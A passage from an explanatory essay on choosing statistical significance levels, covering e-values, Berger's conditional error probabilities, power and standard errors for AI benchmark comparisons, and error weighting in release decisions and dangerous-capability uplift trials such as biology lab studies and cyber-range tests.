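Confidence intervals based on e-values are also wider. Grünwald finds that a 95% interval is about 1.4 times as wide as the usual one, even when the researcher correctly guesses the level and sample size. A wrong guess about the level widens the interval only slightly more. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to large samples without assuming normal data. By its formula, if the guessed level and the one finally used both lie between 0.1% and 20%, the interval is at most 18% wider than with a correct guess.

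In other settings, the loss of power depends on how well researchers can construct the e-value. *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* (2026) simulated social-science studies that analyse the same data in many ways. E-values converted from p-values by simple formulas had more power than those from two general-purpose constructions. P-values usually have more power still, and the article recommends e-values mainly for relatively large samples. One of the conversion formulas, 1/(2√p), turns a p-value of 0.008 into an e-value of only 5.6. Grünwald says that for some common regression models, nobody has yet found e-values that are both powerful and easy to calculate.

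### Berger's conditional error probabilities

Berger (2003), in *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?*, proposed a different way to make the reported error probability reflect the strength of the data. The researcher tests each hypothesis against the other and rejects the one with the smaller p-value. The reported error probability is calculated only from results as strong as the one observed.

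In the running example, averages of 0.62 and −0.62 are equally strong evidence, the first for the alternative and the second for the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, an average of −0.62 is about 15 times as probable as one of 0.62. Among studies with a true null hypothesis and a result of this strength, therefore, about one in 16 lands on the wrong side. In general, the error probability to report with a rejection is

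1 / (1 + likelihood ratio).

| Average of 20 measurements | p-value | Strictest level with the likelihood ratio as e-value | Berger's error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 63% | 39% |
| 0.62 | 0.008 | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| 1.00 | 0.0014 | 1.2% | 1.2% |

A result that barely passes the 5% test therefore has an error probability of 39%. For researchers who haven't stated an alternative, Berger gives a rough conversion that covers a range of plausible alternatives. It puts the error probability at at least 29% for a p-value of 0.05 and at least 11% for 0.01. A well-chosen alternative can give a lower error probability, such as the 6.1% in the table.

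The obvious objection is that the researcher no longer controls where rejection begins. In the running example, it begins at an average of 0, where the error probability is 50%. Berger replies that a reader who sees "rejected, with an error probability of 50%" will understand that the data are inconclusive, and that researchers who dislike this can report "no decision" for weak results.

Berger's figure is also the probability that the null hypothesis is true, if the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand. This makes it easy to interpret, but it is also easy to misuse by overlooking that condition. In a field where nine null hypotheses in ten are true, the average figure of about 6% corresponds to a 37% probability that the null hypothesis is true.

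### Whether this is the right guarantee

The e-value guarantee doesn't give that probability either. Grünwald warns against concluding that, among results reported at 1% or stricter, at most 1% are false. If 99 in 100 null hypotheses in a field are true, and each study takes 20 measurements and uses the likelihood ratio as its e-value, about a fifth of such rejections would be wrong. The guarantee limits an average over all studies with a true null hypothesis, in which a false rejection at 1% counts five times as much as one at 5%.

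Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, concedes that earlier arguments for averaging this ratio rather than something else, including his own, were heuristic. Some researchers instead require only that the overall false positive rate be no higher than the average level chosen. The rule of picking 1% or 5% after the fact narrowly fails that standard, because its false positive rate is 5% and its average level is 4.96%. But the standard is easy to cheat. A researcher could "reject at level p" for every p-value up to 0.05 and name a level just below the p-value in all other studies. The lenient levels in studies that reject nothing would raise the average to about 50%, far above the false positive rate of 5%.

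Koning's first axiom closes this loophole by making validity depend only on how often a procedure reports each decision, with all non-rejections counted as the same decision. The second requires agreement with the ordinary rule when the level is fixed. Under the third, a procedure that chooses its level at random must be valid if the test is valid at every level it might choose, and invalid if the test is invalid at every one. Only the expected ratio satisfies all three axioms.

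E-values satisfy a similar axiom about lotteries that p-values violate. Koning constructs two faulty p-values. Under the null hypothesis, one falls below 0.01 twice as often as it should, and the other falls below 0.05 in 8% of studies. If a coin toss decides which one to report, the result is a valid p-value, whereas an e-value chosen by lot from faulty ones remains faulty. Someone who thinks the coin toss is part of the procedure may see nothing wrong with the p-value result, so the axioms clarify the disagreement without settling it. The dispute over Cox's two measuring sources is similar.

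The method has spread beyond testing. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the error level vary with the data so that a prediction algorithm's list of possible answers stays within a size limit. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) covers cases where developers choose the level after seeing the data as they pick settings for a trained model.

None of this work gives a way to choose the level. The guarantee holds at every level and does not depend on false negatives. False negatives matter only in choosing the e-value, and no single choice is best. Koning points out that power has no natural meaning here, since a researcher who always uses the smallest level that rejects will always reject. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025) find in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* that if the level may depend on the data in any way, almost every e-value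 with an expected value of exactly 1 gives a test that no other test uniformly improves on.

Grünwald suggests one way to take false negatives into account. The decision maker must fix the tolerated expected loss without looking at the data, and could set it equal to the loss from a false negative (doing nothing when action was needed). If the e-value is the likelihood ratio, the decision maker then acts when the ratio is at least the loss from a false positive divided by the loss from a false negative. Someone who considered the two hypotheses equally probable beforehand would use the same rule to minimize expected loss.

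A decision maker with a different prior probability can include it directly in ω. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues prove that Bayesian decisions remain optimal when the losses become known only after the data, but these decisions don't have a limit on false positives that holds for every prior. If the old report gives a likelihood ratio of 15, and cheaper production has lowered the company's ω from 20 to 5, the company should now make the medicine. It doesn't need to know the original researchers' significance level, as long as it lowered ω because of the new costs and not because it wanted to act on the result.

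## Choosing levels when comparing AI models on benchmarks

Buyers and developers of AI models have to choose a significance level when they test whether one model is better than another. They usually compare the models' scores on a benchmark, which is a set of questions or tasks. The null hypothesis is that the new model is no better than the old one, and the alternative is that it is better by a gap large enough to matter. Many comparisons involve no test. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. Arawjo's software for such comparisons uses a 5% level by default.

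Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which language models control a simulated robot. Each model attempts ten tasks, such as playing a toy piano or loading a dishwasher, in ten scenes per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

Suppose a buyer cares about a gap of 10 points, such as success rates of 61% and 51%. If all the episodes are independent, the standard error of the gap is

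√(0.61 × 0.39/100 + 0.51 × 0.49/100) = 0.070,

or 7.0 points. The signal size θ is therefore 1.43, and a one-sided test at 5% has a power of only 42%. Raising it to 80% would take about 300 episodes per model. Astra's 18-point lead over Fable is 2.6 standard errors, which is significant at 1%, but the 2 points between Fable and Sol are only 0.3 standard errors.

### What determines the standard error

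Miller (2024) gives the standard formulas in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treating the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error of one model's score is then √(variance of its question scores/n), where n is the number of questions. If two models answer different questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), as in the robot example.

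If both models answer the same questions, the analyst can calculate the difference on each question and use the variance of those differences instead. Pairing the answers removes the variation that comes from some questions being hard for everyone. When answers are simply right or wrong, the standard error becomes

√((share of questions on which the models disagree − gap²)/n).

If the two robot models faced identical scenes and got different results in 30% of them, the standard error would fall from 7.0 to 5.4 points and the power would rise from 42% to 58%. Pairing requires no extra work beyond keeping the individual results, so there is rarely a reason to compare only the totals.

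Models can also answer the same question differently each time, which adds variance to their scores. Running each question K times and averaging the results divides this added variance by K. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second run cuts the total variance of its score by a third. More runs can cut it by at most two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the benchmark. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, because this can change the score being measured.

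Whether the choice of questions should count as noise depends on the claim being tested. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. A difference between two models can be significant for the benchmark's own questions but not for the wider range. A buyer usually cares about the wider range, because they will use the model on questions that aren't in the benchmark.

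Putting these pieces together gives Miller's formula for the number of questions needed to detect a gap of δ:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × (τ² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ².

Here τ² is the variance across questions of the true gap between the models, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of each model's repeated answers to the same question, averaged over questions. A two-sided test uses z_{α/2} in place of z_α. The formula is equivalent to requiring θ = z_α + z_β.

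To detect a gap of 3 points with 80% power at a two-sided 5% level, Miller calculates that a benchmark needs 969 questions, setting τ² to 1/9 and the other variances to zero. The score distributions and correlation from which Miller derives 1/9 give 1/12 instead, which would lower the number to 727. With 198 questions and noisy answers, the smallest gap detectable with 80% power is 13.2 points from one run per question and 7.5 points from ten.

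### Related questions

These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or include several versions of one problem. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such benchmarks. For each group of related questions, the analyst adds up the differences between the individual scores and the average score, then squares the total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by n. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. If ignoring clusters understated the standard error of the difference between two models' scores by the same factor, a one-sided test with a nominal level of 5% would reject a true null hypothesis 29% of the time.

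For planning, it helps to know how much clustering will matter before running the benchmark. With V questions from each source, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (V − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between scores on questions from the same source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked such predictions against real results. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Software tasks were much less alike. Drawing 40 of them from two code repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict this increase to within a few per cent for a typical new one.

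The robot benchmark has the same ten-by-ten layout as Qiu's mathematics problems. Astra was perfect on three tasks, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. For a buyer interested in only these ten tasks, that consistency lowers the standard error of Astra's score from 4.9 points to at most 3.9. For a buyer who treats the tasks as a sample of household and factory work, the standard error rises to more than 9 points, because the sample could have contained ten different tasks. Some of this variation cancels when two models do badly on the same tasks. But if the correlation for the gap between them is 0.1, the power to detect a 10-point gap falls from 42% to 27%, and if it is 0.3, the power falls to 18%.

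Practice notes are another source of correlation in this benchmark. Each model practises a task five times, and all ten scored episodes of that task start from a copy of the notes it kept. One lucky or unlucky round of practice therefore affects all ten episodes, and only repeating the practice would show by how much.

A developer can check a test's real false positive rate by splitting one version's data in half and comparing the halves. Any difference the test reports is a false alarm. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) did this for a set of checks that decide whether a new version can be released. A test that treated every conversation turn as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users could shift the rates. The seven measures chosen for the checks raised at least one false alarm in 4.5% of splits of held-out data, within the 5% target.

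### Small evaluations

Running an advanced model on a long task can be expensive, so many evaluations have few tasks. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates the power of a comparison on 60 shared tasks. Only tasks on which the two systems get different results are informative, and under the null hypothesis each of these is equally likely to favour either system. If they all favour the same system, the two-sided p-value is 0.063 with five such tasks and 0.031 with six, so a test at the 0.05 level needs at least six. A system that truly fixes 5% of the tasks and spoils none would gain three on average. It would gain six or more only 7.9% of the time, and 80% power would take 157 tasks. A one-sided test needs only five, which raises the power with 60 tasks to 18%.

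*Music I Care About* (2026), which tests how well models perceive music, estimates that the smallest gap its benchmark can detect is 30 points with 15 questions, 8 points with 150 and 2 points with 1,500.

The normal approximation behind these formulas can also fail when there are few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that the usual 95% interval for a model's score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. A two-sided test based on that interval therefore has a real level of 7.5%. If a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for proportions or a simple Bayesian calculation, which can also handle paired and clustered questions.

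The Bayesian calculation also gives the probability that one model is better than another. If each success rate has a uniform prior and the robot episodes are independent, Astra has a 99.5% chance of being better than Fable, and Fable has a 61% chance of being better than Sol. These probabilities are easier to use in a decision than a p-value, but they don't account for clustering or for what the buyer already knew about the models.

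*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a method from the UK AI Security Institute, extends this approach to benchmarks with several layers, such as repeated runs of questions within subjects. The estimate for each group uses some information from the others, which keeps it stable even with fewer than 20 results. This suits the robot benchmark's layout. The method's rule for equivalence is less convincing. It treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Two robot models that each succeeded in 43 episodes would meet this condition, yet the true gap between them could easily be 10 points. To claim equivalence, the analyst should instead check that the interval for the gap excludes every difference large enough to matter.

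The robot benchmark's nine models form 36 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for comparing all of them multiplies the number of questions needed for 80% power by about 2.4. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends including this correction when calculating how many questions a leaderboard needs. The correction makes sense for a publisher who wants every claimed difference to be reliable, but not for a buyer deciding whether to replace one particular model with another, because the other 35 comparisons do not change the loss from either mistake.

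### Large benchmarks

A benchmark with thousands of questions has the opposite problem. The table assumes that the questions are independent and that the two models get different results on 30% of them.

| Questions | θ for a 10-point gap | Smallest gap significant at a one-sided 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.8 points |
| 10,000 | 18.6 | 0.9 points |

With 10,000 questions, a one-point lead is significant at 5%, but a buyer might need a 5-point lead to justify changing models. An observed lead of one point is about 70 billion times more probable if the models are equal than if the true gap is 5 points. If the two errors are equally serious, the best cut-off is 2.5 points, which corresponds to a level of about 2.5 in a million. Luettgau and colleagues make the related complaint that p-values from large datasets give little information about the size of a difference.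 A 95% interval, here from about 0 to 2 points, would show that the gap is too small to justify changing, as in Freeman's trial with two million patients.

### Picking a model for routine use

If a company has no model yet and two candidates cost the same, it should take the one with the higher score. This amounts to testing at the 50% level, which is also the level that minimizes maximum regret when choosing between treatments. A test at 5% would favour whichever model the company happened to call the null hypothesis.

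Suppose replacing the existing model would cost £5,000 in staff time, and a 10-point improvement on tasks like the robot's would be worth £10,000. Switching to a model that is no better then loses £5,000, and failing to switch to one that is 10 points better forgoes a net gain of £5,000. If the company considers these two cases equally probable, the error weight ω is 1.

With 100 independent episodes per model, the best significance level is 24%, with a β of 24%. The company should switch if the new model succeeds in more than five extra episodes. This rule has an expected loss of about £1,190. A 5% test requires 12 extra successes and has an expected loss of £1,590. The 5% level would be right only if a needless switch counted 3.8 times as much as a missed improvement.

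Because ω is 1, the cut-off stays at half the gap that matters, so clustering does not change this company's decision. But it affects how often the decision will be wrong, and therefore whether more testing is worthwhile. If the episodes are independent, running 200 more per model would lower the expected loss to about £540. The company should pay for them if all 400 together cost less than about £650. If the results are strongly clustered by task, it would do better to spend the money on new tasks.

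### Blocking a release

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of its model is less safe than the current one. It gives both versions prompts that invite harmful answers and counts how often each gives one. The null hypothesis is that the new version is no less safe, so rejecting it means blocking the release.

Such differences are hard to detect because harmful answers are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers two models that give harmful answers to 1% and 0.5% of prompts. At a 5% level, the power of eight published prompt sets to detect this difference ranged from 15% (250 prompts) to 59% (2,100 prompts). A one-sided test would need about 3,679 prompts per model to reach 80% power.

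Suppose the developer tests each version on 2,000 prompts, the current version gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 1%. The signal size is then 1.83. The developer thinks that one new version in five has this fault, and that releasing a faulty version would be 16 times as bad as blocking a sound one. The error weight is therefore (0.8 × 1)/(0.2 × 16), or 0.25.

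| Rule | Sound versions blocked (α) | Faulty versions released (β) | ωα + β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if the rise is significant at 5% | 5% | 43% | 0.44 |
| Block every version | 100% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Block unless a test at 5% rules out a rise to 1% | 43% | 5% | 0.16 |
| Best level | 44% | 4.7% | 0.16 |

The ordinary 5% test does worse than blocking every release without testing. The best rule blocks the release if the new version gives even one more harmful answer than the old one, because 2,000 prompts can show little about such rare events. With 10,000 prompts per version, the best level falls to 4.4% and β to 0.8%, so the conventional 5% level would be about right.

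The third rule takes the presence of the fault as the null hypothesis, as Neyman's advice about the worse error would suggest, and at this sample size it happens to be almost as good as the best rule. But with 10,000 prompts it would still release 5% of faulty versions, while the best rule would release fewer than 1%. Minimising expected loss gives the same decision whichever hypothesis is called the null, because exchanging the two hypotheses only exchanges α and β and inverts ω.

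Blocking a release can mean holding it for a few days while the developer runs more prompts. Such a short delay lowers the loss from a false positive and makes a lenient level easier to accept. As in any use of this method, the developer should commit to ω before seeing the new version's results.

### Faults that a level cannot fix

The significance level controls errors from sampling. It does not protect against a benchmark that favours one model for some other reason, and collecting more data makes this bias more likely to produce a significant result.

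Contamination is a common example. If a model's training data included some of the benchmark's questions, it may score higher than it would on new ones. Suppose two models are equally good, but contamination adds 2 percentage points to one model's score, and on 30% of questions only one of them answers correctly. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the contaminated model will score significantly higher 10% of the time with 100 questions and 98% of the time with 10,000. Lowering the level to 0.1% in the larger test still leaves a false positive rate of 71%.

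Benchmark developers can keep their questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that a programme NIST announced in July 2026 tests models on data the models' developers cannot see. Detecting contamination afterwards is harder, because it requires another test, which also has limited power. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) found that some audits with 250 clean questions for comparison could not reach 80% power, however many suspect questions they included.

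Automatic grading can introduce a similar bias. Many evaluations use a language model to judge the answers, and researchers often justify this by showing that the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo found that tests on the judge's raw scores can still produce many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A judge can agree with people on most answers and still slightly favour one model's style. Researchers can correct this bias by having people grade a random sample of the answers, estimating the judge's average error from that sample and adjusting the comparison. The standard error must include the uncertainty in that correction, which lowers θ.

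A benchmark may also measure the wrong thing. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators define the ability they want to measure and test it under conditions close to real use. The mix of questions can matter more than sampling error. In one example from Luettgau and colleagues, a model scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Its average score is 78% across all the questions, but about 66% if the two subjects get equal weight. A company that wants a coding assistant should compare models on the coding questions alone or, better, on a sample of its own work.

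## Choosing levels when testing whether an AI system is dangerous

Developers often use uplift trials to test whether an AI system could help people do harm. One group uses the system, another uses only the internet, and the developer compares how well they do. The usual null hypothesis is that the system does not improve people's results. If a developer treats every non-significant result as clearance, the easiest way to clear a system is to run a small trial, because a small trial is less likely to detect a real improvement.

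Suppose each group has five people, and a dangerous system would raise a person's chance of success from 20% to 60%. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, is significant at a one-sided 5% level only if at least four more people succeed with the system than without it. With this system, that happens 14% of the time, so the developer would clear it in about 86% of trials.

The developer can instead make danger the null hypothesis. The developer states the smallest uplift that would matter, assumes the uplift is at least that large, and clears the system only if the data reject that assumption. The significance level then limits the chance of clearing a dangerous system, in line with Neyman's advice to use it to control the worse error. A developer who runs a small trial will usually be unable to clear any system.

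OpenAI reasoned this way about its Astra model before release. It wrote that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out its Critical level of cyberattack capability, and it scaled up the testing of its safeguards in response. Under the usual null hypothesis, that the model had not reached that level, OpenAI would have waited for proof that it had before scaling up the testing.

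### Non-inferiority tests

Medical researchers call a test with this kind of null hypothesis a non-inferiority test. They choose a margin, the largest deterioration they would tolerate, and try to reject the hypothesis that the new treatment is worse than the old one by at least that much. In practice they calculate a confidence interval for the difference and check that it excludes the margin. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so checking one end is a one-sided test at 2.5%.

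*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish breast-screening trial with this design. In one group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each woman's images, and helped them spot cancers. In the other, two radiologists both read every woman's images without AI. The groups had 53,043 and 52,872 women, respectively (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round, and the margin was 20%.

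The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was just below the margin of 1.20 that the researchers had set, so they could conclude that AI-supported screening was not inferior by that margin.

An ordinary test of the same data finds no significant difference (p = 0.41). A trial a tenth of the size with the same rates would also have found none, but its confidence interval would have run from 0.34 to 2.25, so it could not have ruled out a doubling of interval cancers.

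Even a trial this large would have difficulty passing if the two screening methods were equally good. With about 175 interval cancers in total, the observed ratio had to be below 0.89 to pass. If AI-supported screening were exactly as good as the old method, the trial would pass only about 22% of the time. It passed because the AI group did better than the control group.

A wider margin would have made passing easier, but choosing a margin means judging how much loss is acceptable. The 20% margin here allows about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women. Accepting that risk makes sense only if AI has benefits, and Gommers and colleagues report less reading work for radiologists and a higher share of cancers found at screening (80.5% with AI, 73.8% without).

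An equivalence test adds a second margin on the other side, so the whole interval has to lie between the two. The Swedish trial would fail such a test because its interval allows for 35% fewer interval cancers. That failure doesn't matter for safety, because the second margin only guards against a system being safer than expected. An equivalence test is the right choice when a developer wants to reuse old test results for a compressed copy of a model, because a large change in either direction would cast doubt on those results.

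### When every attempt fails

Some danger tests have no control group, and the evaluator just sets the system a task many times and counts the successes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of them, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed it in none of about ten attempts.

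Ten failures do not show that the true success rate is zero. If the model succeeds with probability p at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. The exact formula is better for smaller samples and also works at other levels. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula of this kind for small safety studies because researchers can choose the level.

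| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound at 5% | Upper bound at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 12 | 22% | 32% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Opus 4.6's failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. That is high for an attacker who can keep trying, because ten attempts at that rate would produce at least one success 95% of the time.

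The number of failures needed to clear a model depends on which success rate would be dangerous and on the error weight ω. Suppose a rate of 10% would be dangerous, and clearing a dangerous model counts ten times as much as raising a false alarm, so ω is 1/10. After n failures, the likelihood ratio for a 10% rate against a rate of zero is 0.9ⁿ. After ten failures the ratio is 0.35, still above 1/10, so the evaluator should treat the model as dangerous even though it has never succeeded. The ratio first falls below 1/10 after 22 failures in a row.

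The same arithmetic applies to AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower 95% bound on the success rate is 78%. If Sol also had 12 attempts, its upper bound is 22%. The Astra models are clearly far better at this task, but Sol's true success rate could still be high enough to worry anyone defending such a network.

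These bounds apply only to the network AISI built and the way it ran the models. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that when a study finds no adverse events, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For a cyber range, that means asking how long each model could keep working and whether its safeguards were switched off, as they were for Zero Energy.

Counting only complete successes also throws away information. Opus 4.6 got through 16 of the 32 steps on average, and Mythos Preview through 22. A model that gets halfway through an attack is probably closer to being dangerous than one that fails at the first step, even if neither completes the attack in ten attempts.

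### What uplift trials have found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of novices doing laboratory biology with language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone, using harmless materials, on tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions.

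The primary outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed, so their planned one-sided 5% test with 90% power needed about 75 people per group. Only 5 of 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) and 4 of 77 in the model group (5.2%) succeeded. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

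A standard interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. This excludes both the 22 points the trial was designed to detect and the 15 points that experts and forecasters had predicted. It also excludes a tripling of the success rate, but not a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few completions, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling.

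The likelihood ratio measures the evidence more directly. As with Lehmann's factory accidents, we can treat the total of nine completions as fixed and calculate the probability of the split between the groups. If the models made no difference, a split of five to four is 2.4 times as probable as it would be if they doubled the odds, and about 6 times as probable as it would be if they tripled them. This is mild evidence against an uplift, but someone with an ω of 1/10 would want odds of more than 10 to 1 before clearing the models, and neither ratio is that high.

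Other outcomes suggested uplift. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without (p = 0.059), a difference that would have been significant at a 6% level. People with the models also tended to get further through each task. The best estimate from a Bayesian model fitted after the trial was that access to the models made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

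METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an account of the trial by one of the trial's senior authors. The null result surprised most experts, and several lowered their estimates of the current risk. The result may still understate what a determined person could do, because participants had to learn how to get good answers and 40% of the group with access to models never uploaded an image. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and by December 2026 the tested models were several generations old, so even a decisive result would not show that current models are safe.

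Effects have been much larger on tasks done at a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) takes this as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. A developer who tested only one kind of task could therefore find uplift or fail to find it, depending on the kind chosen, at any conventional significance level.

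The biggest trial so far covers planning rather than laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon tested an unreleased model by having 527 participants plan imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had the model from the start, some had only public tools, and some wrote a plan with public tools and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

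The trial counted uplift as material only if the improvement on at least one measure of plan quality was significant at 5% after a Bonferroni correction and was at least 10% of the measure's scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and found in a repeat test that the new version no longer exceeded the thresholds.

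Gupta and colleagues give no power calculation for this rule, which is hard to satisfy. If the model truly improves a measure by exactly 10% of the scale, the observed improvement in each comparison will fall short of 10% about half the time, however many people take part. The chance of passing on that measure in both comparisons is therefore between a quarter and a half at best.

The Bonferroni correction lowers the power further, so it is an odd choice when missed uplift is the worse error. The chemical part of the trial compared 45 people who had the model from the start with 92 who had only public tools. With groups of this size, a two-sided 5% test would detect an improvement of half a standard deviation 78% of the time. Correcting for 20 comparisons would lower that to 39%.

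Earlier trials were even smaller. Gupta and colleagues list one with 15 teams that found no significant uplift in planning biological attacks (p = 0.64), and a laboratory pilot with five people in each group, which they call underpowered. A reader who counted the non-significant results in such a list would get an impression of safety, even though few of the studies had enough power to detect a danger.

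### What a null result is worth

A trial about the size of Hong and colleagues' shows how much the level matters. Suppose 75 people have an AI system and 75 do not. The success rate is 5% without the system, and a dangerous system would raise it to 15%. The difference then has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points and the signal size θ is 2.07, so a one-sided 5% test has a power of 0.66.

To set ω, the developer has to compare the two losses, and can start from the forecasts in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. Suppose a threefold uplift raises the chance by half, from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1.5 in 1,000, and an outbreak would cost £1 trillion. Releasing a dangerous system then adds £500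 million a year to the expected loss. If holding back a harmless system costs £50 million over the same year, and the system is as likely to be dangerous as not, ω is 1/10.

These inputs are all debatable, but a developer who thought the system had only a one in ten chance of being dangerous would get the same ω if missing the danger were 90 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is not extreme when the danger is a possible epidemic.

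| Rule | Harmless systems held back (α) | Dangerous systems cleared (β) | ωα + β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back if the uplift is significant at 5% | 5% | 34% | 0.34 |
| Hold back every system | 100% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Clear only if a 5% test rules out a 10-point uplift | 34% | 5% | 0.08 |
| Best level | 53% | 1.6% | 0.07 |

With these weights the best α is about 0.5, so the developer should hold the system back unless the people who have it do worse than those who don't. The ordinary 5% test again has a higher expected loss than holding back every system without testing, this time more than three times as high.

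Suppose the developer learns only that the result was not significant at 5%. If the system had a 50% chance of being dangerous before the test, it now has a 26% chance. If missing a danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, release has the lower expected loss only when that chance is below 9%, so the null result is weak ground for release. The size of the observed difference is more informative. If 4 people succeeded without the system and 9 with it, the difference would not be significant, but it would be more likely with a dangerous system than a harmless one.

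A larger trial removes most of the conflict. With about 330 people in each group, 5% becomes the best level for an ω of 1/10, and β falls to 0.3%.

### Error rates in safety frameworks

The leading AI developers have published frameworks that tie a model's release to thresholds of danger. Gupta and colleagues compared the frameworks of Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The passages they quote describe who might misuse a model and what it would help them do. Amazon's, for example, refers to a model that lets people "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. None of the passages gives a significance level, a power or a numerical size for the uplift that matters, so Gupta and colleagues had to supply the 5% level and the 10% margin.

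OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks has the same form. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The definition does not specify how many systems or how often the model must succeed, so two evaluators could disagree about whether a record like Sol's on Zero Energy is relevant to the threshold.

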